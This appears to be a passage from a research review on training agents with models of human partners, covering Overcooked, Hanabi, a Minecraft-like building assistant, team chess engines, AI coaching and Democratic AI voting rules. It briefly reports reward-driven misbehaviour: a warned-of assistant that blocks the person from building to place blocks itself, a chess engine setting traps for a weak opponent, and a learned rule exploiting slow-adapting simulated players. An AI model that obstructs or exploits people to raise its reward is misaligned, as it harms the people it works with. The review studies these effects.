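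Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play, where an agent that stands in a corner earns no reward because its copy does the same, and then gradually shifted training to the imitator. In Cramped Room, the agent trained only with itself for the first 500,000 steps. The share of self-play then fell linearly, reaching zero at 3 million steps. In Asymmetric Advantages, it reached zero at 7 million steps. Forced Coordination needed no self-play, because neither cook can serve a soup there without the other.

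The agent also needed help to serve its first soup, since a beginner acting at random will rarely complete the whole sequence of steps. The researchers gave small extra rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking, and taking soup from the pot. They steadily reduced these extra rewards to zero, so that by the end the agent was rewarded only for serving soup.

### Scores with the held-out imitator

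Carroll and colleagues tested each kind of agent with the held-out imitator in all five kitchens. They ran each training procedure five times and averaged the scores over 100 games of 400 steps.

Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the imitator. Population training gave similar results. It has three agents practise in every pairing, and occasionally replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best one that has altered training settings. Three agents that learn together can also settle on the same habits, although the researchers had thought that several partners might make an agent more flexible.

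When the practice clone played in the agent's place, it usually did better than either of these. The agent trained with the clone did better still, coming closer to the "gold standard", an agent trained with the held-out imitator itself. Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences between the two imitators.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent and the imitator unexpectedly outscored a pair of self-play agents when the agent was in one of the two starting positions. Carroll and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning has trouble mastering the role that the imitator was playing. If so, even a flawed imitator can be better at part of the task than an agent trained for millions of steps.

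### A planner with a slightly wrong imitator

An agent that has a model of its partner can also plan ahead instead of learning by trial and error. Carroll and colleagues tried this in two kitchens, the only ones where the calculation was feasible.

The first planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took one step, and planned again after seeing what the other cook did. Two of these planners together outscored two self-play agents. Paired with the imitator, the planner did far worse, largely because its plans relied on perfectly efficient movement, but the imitator, like a person, was much slower.

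The second planner used an imitator to predict what the other cook would do next. It did well when this was an exact copy of the test imitator. But when it used the practice imitator, which was only slightly different, it often got stuck for the rest of the game and earned little or no reward.

To keep the search manageable, the researchers had every agent in this test always take its most likely action. Suppose the planner wants to pass through a gap that the other cook is blocking. The practice imitator's most likely action is to step aside, so the planner predicts that and walks forward. The test imitator's most likely action is to walk forward too, so they collide and neither moves. Since the situation hasn't changed, the planner makes the same prediction, the test imitator makes the same move, and this repeats indefinitely. Planning again at every step does not help, because the planner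 does not learn from its failed prediction.

A little randomness would usually be enough to clear the gap. If the other cook had a 20% chance of stepping aside at each step, the gap would clear within ten steps in 89% of cases. The agents trained by reinforcement learning had practised with an imitator that sampled its actions from its predicted probabilities, so they had experience of a partner who did not always take the most likely action. The planner's failure is therefore a reason to plan with all of the imitator's action probabilities, but not necessarily to avoid planning.

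### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one kind of agent, trained by self-play, by population training or with the imitator. Everyone played all five kitchens in the same order.

The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five kitchens, the agents' scores differed by a statistically significant amount, with $F(2, 224) = 6.49$. $F$ is the ratio of the variation in scores between agents to the variation among games with the same agent, and a ratio this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. After correction for multiple comparisons, the agent trained with the imitator was significantly better than the self-play agent ($p = 0.01$) and the population-trained agent ($p < 0.01$).

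The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers left out 41 games, out of at most 300, some because the person did nothing or the game ended early, and others because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. When the researchers put these uncooperative games back, $F$ fell to 4.10 and the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$). Some real users will also test an agent's limits, so the analysis that includes them is at least as relevant to how the agent would do in practice. The reviewer also noted that the error bars were clearly separate in only two kitchens.

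A larger experiment has since confirmed the main result. Strouse and colleagues rebuilt the game, trained their own imitators on 12,000 steps of human play per kitchen, and had 114 people play with every kind of agent. The agent trained with an imitator again beat the self-play agent ($p < 0.001$), but an agent trained with a varied population of agents and no human data beat both.

### Using both pots, leading and following

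Carroll and colleagues watched the games to explain the extra points, and they present their conclusions as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, which has two pots, self-play agents used only the top one. If the person filled the bottom pot, the agent got stuck waiting for soup from the top one. The agent trained with the imitator used whichever pot suited the situation, as people did.

The method may not reliably produce this effect. In Strouse and colleagues' experiment, the agent trained with an imitator strongly preferred one pot, as the self-play agent did.

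In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually insisted on one direction for each part of the job and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the imitator sometimes led and sometimes followed. When it was carrying a dish to collect a soup, it took the shorter path even if someone was in the way. When it was carrying an onion, it tended to go whichever way the person had chosen. Nobody programmed this behavior, but it makes sense if the imitator was more likely to yield to an agent carrying a dish than to one carrying an onion.

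A simpler difference, according to Strouse and colleagues, is that people stand still for much of the game. A self-play agent's partner hardly ever stands still by the end of training, so the agent is unfamiliar with a motionless cook. An imitator copies people's pauses, and an agent trained with it learns to work around them.

### Why people narrowed the gap

The advantage over self-play was smaller with real people than with the held-out imitator. One reason is that the practice imitator resembled the held-out one more than it resembled a person, and in two kitchens it modeled people poorly.

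Carroll and colleagues also think people made up for some of the self-play agents' faults. The imitator cannot adapt, but a person notices after a few collisions that the agent always goes clockwise, and starts going clockwise too. This helps a self-play agent most, because its habits are rigid enough to learn and ignoring them hurts performance. People have less to gain by adapting to an agent that already gives way some of the time. Self-play agents therefore probably do better with people than tests with a fixed imitator suggest.

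Training with a fixed imitator also doesn't teach the agent to show its partner better routines. If a person would learn a better routine after seeing it twice, the agent should demonstrate it, but a fixed imitator never learns, so the agent earns no reward for demonstrating. *NestRL* (2026) proposes a training method for mutual adaptation and tests it in a version of Overcooked where each cook can reach only some of the ingredients.

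### One agent for many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) trained one agent for all five kitchens but still used a separate imitator in each. Training took about 119 million steps and 48 hours on one graphics processor.

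They removed every step in which both cooks stood still from the imitator's training data, and they gave rare actions more weight in the loss, in inverse proportion to how often people took them. They say these changes improved the imitator's performance, but both may also make it less like a person. In the corridor, where 80% of people step right, each step to the right would get a weight of 1/0.8 and each step to the left 1/0.2, so the two sides would count equally and the imitator would step right only half the time. An agent practising with it would have no reason to prefer the right. The distortion is smaller in a kitchen, where the situation often leaves only one sensible action. Even there, people often pause, and practising with an imitator that seldom does would prepare an agent poorly for working with them.

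An agent trained this way averaged 102.5 points with unfamiliar partners: a self-play agent, a held-out imitator and a player that moved at random. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues then split the agent into two networks, one that chooses the next subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and one that carries it out. Trained with the same imitators, the split agent averaged 151.6 points. In a study with 47 people, it also scored significantly higher than the undivided agent, and people preferred it 58% of the time.

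The undivided agent's skill depended heavily on the exact layouts of the five kitchens. When the researchers swapped two tiles in each kitchen and paired the agent with a copy of itself, it averaged 10.6 points, compared with 111.9 for the split agent. Another remedy is to train in more kitchens. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) describes training with a fixed imitator in 500 new kitchens per round for 500 rounds, or 100 million steps in all.

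### Other changes to the practice partner

A single clone gives the agent only one partner to practise with. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) fits a generative model to human play and samples many different partners from it. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) steers an imitator with short descriptions of how to play, such as putting speed before precision.

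*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* keeps the frozen partners but uses the imitator only for testing. The agent practises with self-play agents in thousands of generated kitchens. Its network also learns to predict the next situation, and predicting this well requires anticipating the partner's move. The game now runs at about 30,000 steps a second on one graphics processor, so a billion steps takes a little over nine hours.

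### The same recipe in Hanabi

Dizdarević and colleagues trained Hanabi agents as Carroll and colleagues had trained theirs, starting with self-play and moving to a clone. They then tested the agents with their repaired imitators.

A clone fitted to a small set of human games averaged only 2.1 points with these test partners, mostly because it kept losing all three lives. An agent trained with such a clone averaged 19.4, almost twice the self-play agent's 10.2. An agent may therefore learn a good deal about how people give hints even from an imitator that can hardly finish a game. An agent trained with a clone fitted to the researchers' full collection averaged 22.6, about the same as two test partners playing together. That score is inflated because the clone and the test partners were trained on the same recordings. Another agent, trained without human data, reached 21.0.

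The agent that scored 19.4 did not play like a person. Its cross-entropy on human moves was 10.8, while giving all 20 moves equal probability would get 3.0. It apparently gave almost all the probability to its preferred move, and people often chose a different one. It still worked well with humanlike partners, which is the method's only goal.

With three players, the agent needs two partners, and Dizdarević and colleagues varied whether it practised with copies of itself, one clone or two clones. This was less successful, with the agent averaging 11.9 points when its clones were trained on the small set of games and 18.8 when they were trained on the full collection.

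### When only the person knows the goal

Everyone in Overcooked knows that the goal is to serve soup. One of Carroll's co-authors explains in the post *human ai collaboration* that the study deliberately left out the harder problem of learning what a person wants while also learning to work with them, because the algorithms of the time couldn't handle it.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems in a building game based on Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. Every correct change to a block earns the pair 1 point, and every wrong one loses them 1 point. When a frozen imitator takes the person's place, this is again a single-agent problem, but the agent has to act without seeing the blueprint.

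The assistant trained with PPO built essentially none of the house, and only 7% of it after several improvements. An assistant that does not know the plan will usually put a block in the wrong place, so it first learns to do nothing. The imitator's own successes and mistakes also add some noise to the score. Counting only the assistant's blocks in the score helped slightly, but this no longer maximises the joint return. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could teach an assistant to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

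Their solution, AssistanceZero, trains one network to choose moves and to predict the finished house and the person's next action. A search uses these predictions to look ahead. Because the predictions are probabilities, one wrong guess need not trap the assistant as it trapped the Overcooked planner. With a cloned builder, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's block changes from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the search had mainly helped it to learn.

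Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight builders that the partner agent could practise with. The clones learned from 18 recorded sessions by five people. The table compares three of the eight with real people.

| Builder | Cross-entropy on people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for reward, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone with piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
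| People | – | 80% |

The clone predicted single actions best but built half as fast as a person. The piKL version predicted almost as well and built nearly as fast as a person. The researchers trained an assistant with each builder and tested it with all the other builders, and the piKL builders seemed to produce the best assistants.

They then compared two assistants, one trained with the best piKL builder and one trained to copy a human expert who had helped in the recorded sessions. When working with the piKL builder, the first assistant built 26% of the house and the second built 3%. Real people rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the second 1.7, and the human expert 4.0. People also needed significantly fewer block changes with the first assistant than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, it would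 remove the rest.

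## Training a strong agent to help a weaker player

A chess engine can see winning plans that a human partner could never carry out. Suppose the two of them share the white pieces, and a coin flip before each White move decides which of them makes it. The engine is choosing between a sacrifice and a quiet move. The sacrifice wins 90% of the time if White's next move is exactly right and 30% of the time otherwise, while the quiet move wins 75% of the time either way. The engine would always find the right next move, but the person finds it only 40% of the time. White therefore gets it right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the sacrifice wins

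$$0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 72\%$$

of the time. The quiet move is better for this team, although the sacrifice is better chess. An engine that learned by self-play would value the sacrifice at 90%, because in training it always made the next move itself.

### Two kinds of team chess

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes chess engines built to partner with a weaker player. Each team in its games paired a strong engine with a copy of Maia 1100, a model that imitates Lichess players rated 1100. Players with that rating are stronger than about a fifth of the site's players.

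In one version of the game, a coin flip decides which partner moves, and the partners cannot consult each other. The other version is *hand and brain*, which grandmasters and amateurs both play. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. In this setup, the strong engine was always the brain and Maia was always the hand. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when his hand is a weaker player, he often names a piece that is not the best choice but suits his partner better.

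The opposing team paired Leela with another copy of Maia 1100, so the teams differed only in their strong engine. This version of Leela is rated about 3050, higher than any human.

The researchers tried three ways of building a more compatible engine:

- **Maia with search** explores possible continuations using Maia's own move probabilities and evaluations. It therefore plans as if everyone in the game played like Maia, and it needs no strong engine at all.
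- **The look-ahead engine** has models of the other players. In coin-flip chess, it takes five promising moves and works through the four equally likely ways that the next two coin flips could fall. It uses Leela to evaluate the resulting positions and plays the move with the best average. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
- **Retrained Leela** learns by reinforcement learning in mixed teams. Leela and Maia played 10,000 games together, and the researchers then adjusted Leela's network to fit the moves and results.

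### Worse at chess, better as a partner

The table gives each engine's share of the points, counting a draw as half a win. In the team games, the opponents were always Leela and Maia.

| Strong engine | Coin-flip chess | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia with search | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead engine | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% |
| Retrained Leela | 55% | about 55% | 12.5% or less |
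| Maia without search | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three compatible engines beat Leela's team but lose most of their ordinary games to Leela. The last row shows that a weak engine does not necessarily suit Maia better than Leela does.

Retrained Leela shows the trade-off within a single method, because learning to predict a weak player's moves made it a weaker player but a better partner. When the researchers trained a version only on Leela's moves, without Maia's, that version scored higher against Leela in ordinary chess, at 36.5%, but its share in coin-flip chess fell to 52%.

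### Helping one partner and tricking the other

To see where the extra points came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered the team's chance of winning. In coin-flip chess, the look-ahead engine's moves lowered it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for the opposing Leela's. Its Maia partner's moves lowered it by an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the opposing Maia's. The look-ahead engine therefore lost 0.21 points on each of its own moves relative to Leela, but gained 0.84 on each of its partner's relative to the opposing Maia.

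The two copies of Maia were identical, so the difference must have come from the positions they faced. An engine can help its partner by leaving it easy positions, or trick the opposing Maia by leaving difficult ones. The coin flips made it possible to separate these effects, because sometimes the strong engine had just moved and sometimes its partner had.

The opposing Maia lost 1.38 more points after a move by the look-ahead engine than after a move by that engine's partner. Leela had no such effect on the Maia it was facing. The look-ahead engine also reduced the losses on its partner's next move, by 1.88 points when Leela had moved in between and by 0.61 when the opposing Maia had. The other two engines relied more on steering the game over many moves towards positions where their own Maia did better than the opposing one.

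The researchers then built one look-ahead engine that only set traps and another that only helped. The trapping version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57%. Most cooperative tasks have no opposing beginner to trick, so the 57% is probably the better guide to what this method could achieve in them.

A good brain has to overrule its hand when the hand is about to make a serious mistake, so agreeing with the weaker player isn't enough. When Maia with search was the brain and named the type of piece, its own choice of move matched its hand's 60% of the time, compared with 44% for Leela. But when Maia chose all its moves without a brain, it scored only 40% against Leela's team.

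### Partners the engines were not built for

No people played in these experiments. In the main results, each engine's partner was the exact version of Maia that the engine had been built for, and a real person would never match that model exactly.

Changing the partner reduced the advantage. When Maia 1900 replaced Maia 1100 on both coin-flip teams, the look-ahead engine built for Maia 1100 scored 53%, compared with 65.5% for one built for Maia 1900. Maia with search fell to 41.5%. The reverse change did less harm. All the engines built for Maia 1900 still beat Leela's team when the partners were Maia 1100. Hamade and colleagues suspect that engines built for weak players set traps that stronger players avoid, while engines built for stronger players only miss some opportunities. If so, overestimating the weaker players is safer in this game than underestimating them.

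They also paired the look-ahead engine with 23 models of individual Lichess players, though the engine itself used only the general Maia model closest to each player's rating. The median score was 53.3%, and the engine was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. But it scored only 44% when paired with a version of Stockfish weakened to Maia 1100's strength. The partner's style mattered as well as its strength, which fits the earlier finding that weakened engines make different mistakes from people.

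Real players are presumably closer to Maia than to a weakened Stockfish, but only a test with people could show how much of the advantage would remain. Such a test is practical, since *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) had people play a modified hand and brain with a Maia teammate, although it studied when people prefer each role.

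### Choosing between a person's move and an engine's

In a series of chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of a person and a program, known as *centaurs*, finished ahead of the best people and the best programs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) simulated such a team with Maia 1900 as the person and a version of Leela as the program, both playing without search. When the two proposed the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a "manager" chose between the two moves. Each arrangement played 1,000 games against Stockfish.

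| Who decides | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Stockfish as manager | 48–50% |
| Manager trained by reinforcement learning | 54% |
| Simulated "oracle" | 80% |

At its deepest setting, the Stockfish manager would have scored 94% if it had played the games itself. It helped the team much less because it evaluated each proposed move as if it would play the rest of the game, the same error as in the sacrifice example. The trained manager was given only the position, not the proposed moves. It learned which player's move to choose in each position because, during training, the researchers played out both proposals to the end of the game with the team making the remaining moves.

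The oracle could simulate both teammates and the opponent, so nobody could use it in a real game. Its score shows how much the team could gain from better choices.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, uses *synergy* for a team that outperforms both its human and AI members, and *augmentation* for cases where the person only does better than before. Synergy became harder to achieve as Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions. With a moderately stronger Leela, both managers still improved on Leela alone, but with the two strongest versions neither did. The oracle still made large gains, mostly by choosing Maia's move in a small number of important positions. A much weaker player may therefore still be able to contribute, but only in rare positions that are hard to recognise.

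A team that includes Leela can reach positions unlike those in Maia's training games, so the researchers checked whether Maia still had human biases there. They collected 10,000 positions where Maia and Leela chose different moves. Maia was more inclined than Leela to capture, give check, castle and bring out its major pieces, as people are, and it made fewer moves at the edges of the board. But it did not avoid backward moves more than Leela did, although people tend to overlook them. Maia therefore still differed from an engine in mostly human ways, but this is modest evidence because it doesn't show that people would have chosen the same moves.

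### Inferring what the person is building

A strong agent can also need help because the weaker player knows something it does not. In Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, only the person sees the blueprint, so the assistant has to infer from the person's actions which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses to help build.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a small version of this problem, in which a robot must infer which of two shapes a person is building. Suppose the shapes are an L and a T, and people put the next block to the side 80% of the time when building the L and 30% of the time when building the T. If both shapes seemed equally likely beforehand, a block to the side raises the probability of the L to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If the robot's model of people gave 50% for both shapes, the robot would learn nothing from the same block. An inaccurate imitator can therefore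 mislead an agent about both what people want and what they will do.

AssistanceZero cannot list all the possible houses, so its network learns from simulated games to predict the type of block at each location. With 1 point for a correct block and −1 for a wrong one, placing a block that is right with probability $p$ earns on average

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. This helps to explain why the assistant can dig out a foundation once the person has marked its outline, but needs more evidence before adding decorations. It also accounts for the way the assistant responds to corrections. When the person breaks one block of a wall that is too high, the rest of that row probably does not belong there either. The assistant needs a memory to do this, and a version without one contributed nothing useful.

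Practicing with the piKL builders also seemed to produce the best assistants, and practicing with the two builders trained only for reward produced the worst.

In a small user study, 16 people each built the same house five times: once for practice, once alone, once with each of two AI assistants, and once with an expert human helper. To keep the comparison fair, the order varied and nobody told them which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero more helpful than the other AI assistant but less helpful than the expert.

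In simulation, the assistant raised the share of the house completed only slightly, from 90.0% to 92.6%, but it cut the builder's block changes from 245 to 179. Its main benefit was saving the builder work, which is more useful to someone who wants a house than to someone who wants to learn to build.

### Coaching for later skill

Help that improves the joint score can leave people less able to play well alone. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes an experiment in which more than 200 chess-club students trained for three months. All the students received an alert when a position contained an important opportunity, and feedback after they moved. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the only difference between the two groups was that students in one group also had a button that revealed the best move.

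The students with the button improved by 30%, and the others by 64%. The gap remained weeks after the training. By the end of the training, students with the button were using it every three or four moves, although some told interviewers they knew it would not help them win later. Both groups had some AI help, so the experiment does not show whether the alerts were better than practice without AI.

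*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a school trial in which roughly 1,000 students practised mathematics. Access to GPT-4 raised students' scores by 48% during practice but lowered them by 17% in a later exam without it, compared with students who never had access.

A coach should therefore earn its reward from what the person can do alone. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, call this the *value of independence*:

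$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; \text{no help from time } t \text{ onwards}\right],$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task. The learner wants to do well now and the coach is rewarded for how well the learner would do without it, so this is no longer a game with a shared reward.

Training a coach also requires a practice partner that can learn, which a frozen imitator cannot do. Wang and colleagues therefore simulated a learner whose skill can change after each success or failure. In their simulation, beginners are most likely to improve after a success, while skilled learners gain more from their failures. The coach's reward at each step is the change in the learner's skill, so the rewards add up to the learner's total improvement.

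These rules are plausible assumptions and were not fitted to recordings of people learning. The simulated learner's mistakes are only random departures from expert play, which is the same weakness Boltzmann rationality has. The researchers varied the learning rates across simulated learners so that the coach would not depend on one set of rates.

In a test of the coach, 33 people flew a drone in a racing simulator. The drone followed a blend of the learner's commands and an expert program's, and the coach set the expert's weight. It gave beginners more help than it gave skilled learners, and the amount changed sharply near the gates. After about 40 minutes of training, people flew alone again. Their lap times had fallen by 27.9% with this coach, 11.3% with help that faded on a fixed schedule, and 6.2% with an assistant that intervened only as much as necessary.

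The study does not establish that the new coach was better than the alternatives. Each group had only 11 people, and the direct comparisons gave $p$-values between 0.09 and 0.16. Nobody practised without help, so it is also unclear how much people would have improved just by flying for 40 minutes.

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, did include unaided practice. Their method looks for situations where help makes a large difference to the result, on the theory that these are neither too easy nor too hard to learn from. If help would raise a driver's expected score from 40 to 80 at one bend and from 90 to 92 at another, the driver has more to learn at the first bend. The assistant then steers towards such situations while trying to do the task well, and gives the two aims equal weight.

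In a racing simulator, people who had practised with this assistant improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as people whose controls had been blended with an expert's. People who practised alone improved even more, but they had about twice as many collisions during practice and drove less smoothly afterwards. In a parking task, people who had practised with the assistant improved the most, mainly when starting from an angle they had not practised. Only ten people used each method in each task, and they were tested straight after practising, so the results are weak evidence about lasting skill.

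### Which result should the agent optimise?

The right objective depends on how often the person will have to act without the agent. Suppose heavy help earns 10 points a game but leaves the person scoring 4 alone, while light help earns 8 points a game and leaves the person scoring 7 alone. If the person plays a fraction $f$ of all future games alone, the average scores are

$$\text{heavy: } 10 - 6f, \qquad \text{light: } 8 - f.$$

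Light help is better when $f$ is above 40%. An emergency braking system can reasonably maximise immediate safety, because drivers do not need to learn to drive without it. A chess tutor should put nearly all the weight on later games, since its students will play those alone.

Researchers who want to know whether people have learned from the agent need to test them without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people scored higher on logic puzzles with AI help than they did afterwards without it. A high joint score is therefore poor evidence that the person has learned anything.

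Even when later skill does not matter, the task score can leave out the person's effort. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the user's and the assistant's actions from the reward for reaching the goal. In the building game, a similar penalty would directly reward the assistant for the 66 block changes it saved, which the existing score rewards only indirectly. But if the score penalizes the person's effort and gives no value to practice, a sufficiently capable agent should do everything it can by itself.

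Other proposals try to preserve people's ability to choose. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a writing and coding assistant to complete only text that is easy to predict and leave the important decisions to the person. The assistant doesn't need to infer the person's goal, but the predictable text it completes may be what a beginner needs to practise. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the idea to many people, which requires deciding how much each person's gains count. Its objective fairly combines their power to achieve their goals, both between people and over time.

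## Designing rules for groups by simulating their members

A trained agent can set the rules a group works under, such as how its members share the money they earn together. Economists call the design of such rules *mechanism design*. Testing rules in simulation requires an imitator for every member of the group, because people change what they do in response to a new rule. For example, a generous rule can leave everyone poorer if the people who pay for it stop contributing.

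### The investment game

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, studied this problem with a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, one player, the "head", receives 10 coins. The other three, the "tail" players, receive equal amounts of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a rule then divides it among the players.

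The researchers began with three rules from political philosophy. The *strict egalitarian* rule divides the fund equally. The *libertarian* rule gives each player 1.6 coins for every coin they put in. The *liberal egalitarian* rule pays each player according to the fraction of their coins they put in, so a tail player who gives 2 coins out of 2 receives as much as a head who gives 10 out of 10. The table shows what each player has at the end of a round if the tail players start with 2 coins and contribute both.

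| Rule | Head contributes all 10 coins | Head contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | head 6.4, tails 6.4 | head 12.4, tails 2.4 |
| Libertarian | head 16, tails 3.2 | head 10, tails 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | head 6.4, tails 6.4 | head 10, tails 3.2 |

Only the libertarian rule gives the head a reason to contribute, but it leaves the group as unequal as before. The strict egalitarian rule also gives the tail players a reason to keep their coins, because they get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute.

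Real players behaved much as these calculations predict. Contributions fell from round to round under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with few coins quickly learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat. A popular rule therefore has to please the three tail players while keeping the head player, who has the most coins, willing to contribute.

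### Training a rule to win votes

Koster and colleagues call their method Democratic AI. They recorded about 4,000 people playing under various rules and fitted a recurrent network to predict each player's next contribution. The network takes every player's endowment, latest contribution and latest payout as input, and outputs a probability for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins.

The imitators voted by a separate formula. In pilot games, the best predictor of people's votes was how much the fund had paid them relative to their endowment. Write $r_A$ for a player's total payout under rule A, divided by the number of coins the player receives each round. The imitator prefers rule A to rule B with probability

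$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If two rules would otherwise pay the same, one extra coin over the whole game raises this probability from 50% to 67% for a player who receives 2 coins a round, but only to 53% for one who receives 10. It therefore takes fewer coins to win a poorer player's vote.

The rule is a small network that takes one round's endowments and contributions and returns each player's share of the fund. It has no memory and treats all four players alike. At each of 10,000 training steps, groups of imitators played 512 games under this rule and 512 under a rival, then voted. The rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among blends of the three philosophies. A policy-gradient method then adjusted the network to raise the expected number of votes. The researchers could calculate most of this adjustment exactly, because the game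 is simple arithmetic. They used sampled games to estimate only the effect on the imitators' choices, because those choices are whole numbers of coins.

### Elections among real players

New participants played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted on which to play again for money. Nobody explained the rules to them. The chance of replaying a rule equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting tactically.

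The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule (513 of 776), 60.8% against the libertarian rule (450 of 740) and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule (951 of 1,744). *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, breaks down the votes by endowment and compares them with the imitators' votes. The table gives the learned rule's share of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule.

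| Coins per tail player | Real votes | Imitators' votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

The imitators correctly predicted that the learned rule would win narrowly overall, but not how much the result would depend on inequality. In the most unequal groups, most people voted for the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues call the two most unequal conditions a tie, with 47.4% of votes for the learned rule, but their one-sided test could detect a win for that rule and not a loss.

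Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute. The main difference is that it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half. Koster and colleagues conclude that people prefer rules that punish free riders. Players may also have liked the learned rule's effect on their earnings, since votes closely followed payouts.

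The researchers also trained 61 former players as referees, who divided the fund by hand and earned £2 for every vote they won. In groups where the tail players had 4 coins, the learned rule won 62.4% of votes against the human referees. The referees were reluctant to give the head a low payout, and they gave too little to tail players who had contributed most of their coins. But the referees had practised on only a few simulated games, so more experienced people might have done better.

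### Rational players in place of imitators

Economists often assume that people maximise their own earnings. If they did, recordings of people would be unnecessary. To test this assumption, Koster and colleagues trained a second rule in the same way but replaced the imitators with simulated rational players. Each started with a random level of generosity, knew the rule exactly, and after every round adjusted its contribution in the direction that would earn it more. The rational players voted by the same formula as the imitators, so the comparison isolates how members contribute, but the second rule still relied on some human data.

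When 736 people played under both rules, 57.2% voted for the rule trained with imitators. It got 55.4% of the votes in groups whose tail players had 2 coins, 51.4% with 4, 66.7% with 6 and 64.5% with 8. In groups with equal endowments it got 47.9% (71 of 148 votes), so the two rules were about equally popular.

In unequal groups, the rule trained with rational players gave most of the fund to the three tail players, who have three of the four votes. Real head players, who have the larger endowment, soon stopped contributing, and the tail players also ended up with less. The simulated heads may have taken longer to stop, because the researchers had chosen learning speeds that let rational players settle down only near the end of the ten rounds. If so, the rule had learned to exploit players who react more slowly than real people do. With equal endowments, there is no rich player to drive away,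 and assuming rational players did no harm.

This is evidence against only one model of rational players, so other rules designed without recordings could still work. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained a rule entirely with simulated learners to maximize total earnings rather than votes. The simulated players adapted to a fixed rule for ten steps, and training then adjusted the rule to raise their total earnings over the whole period. In a similar game with 236 groups of people, this rule produced higher total earnings than equal sharing or either kind of proportional sharing. Recordings may matter less when the goal is total earnings, which do not depend on how people vote. But the study did not compare this rule with one trained on imitators, and the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses because they came from random substitutes for people who had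 dropped out.

### Recording people again as the rules change

Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe a paradox. Designers need good imitators to find a good rule, but they also need the good rule in order to record how people behave under it. Democratic AI dealt with this partly by including games played under earlier versions of its rule. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, made repeated recording the core of the method, starting from an untrained rule:

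1. Groups of four people play two games under the current rule and vote for the game they preferred.
2. The researchers fit imitators to all the recordings so far. One network predicts contributions, and another predicts votes from the whole course of a game.
3. The rule trains against a copy of itself, with both competing for the imitators' votes.
4. If the new version beats the earlier ones in simulation by a worthwhile margin, the cycle starts again.

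In the first step, both games have the same rule, so they differ only because people played them differently. But if people tend to vote for games in which generous players did well, the voting network can still learn this preference, and training will push the rule toward producing such games.

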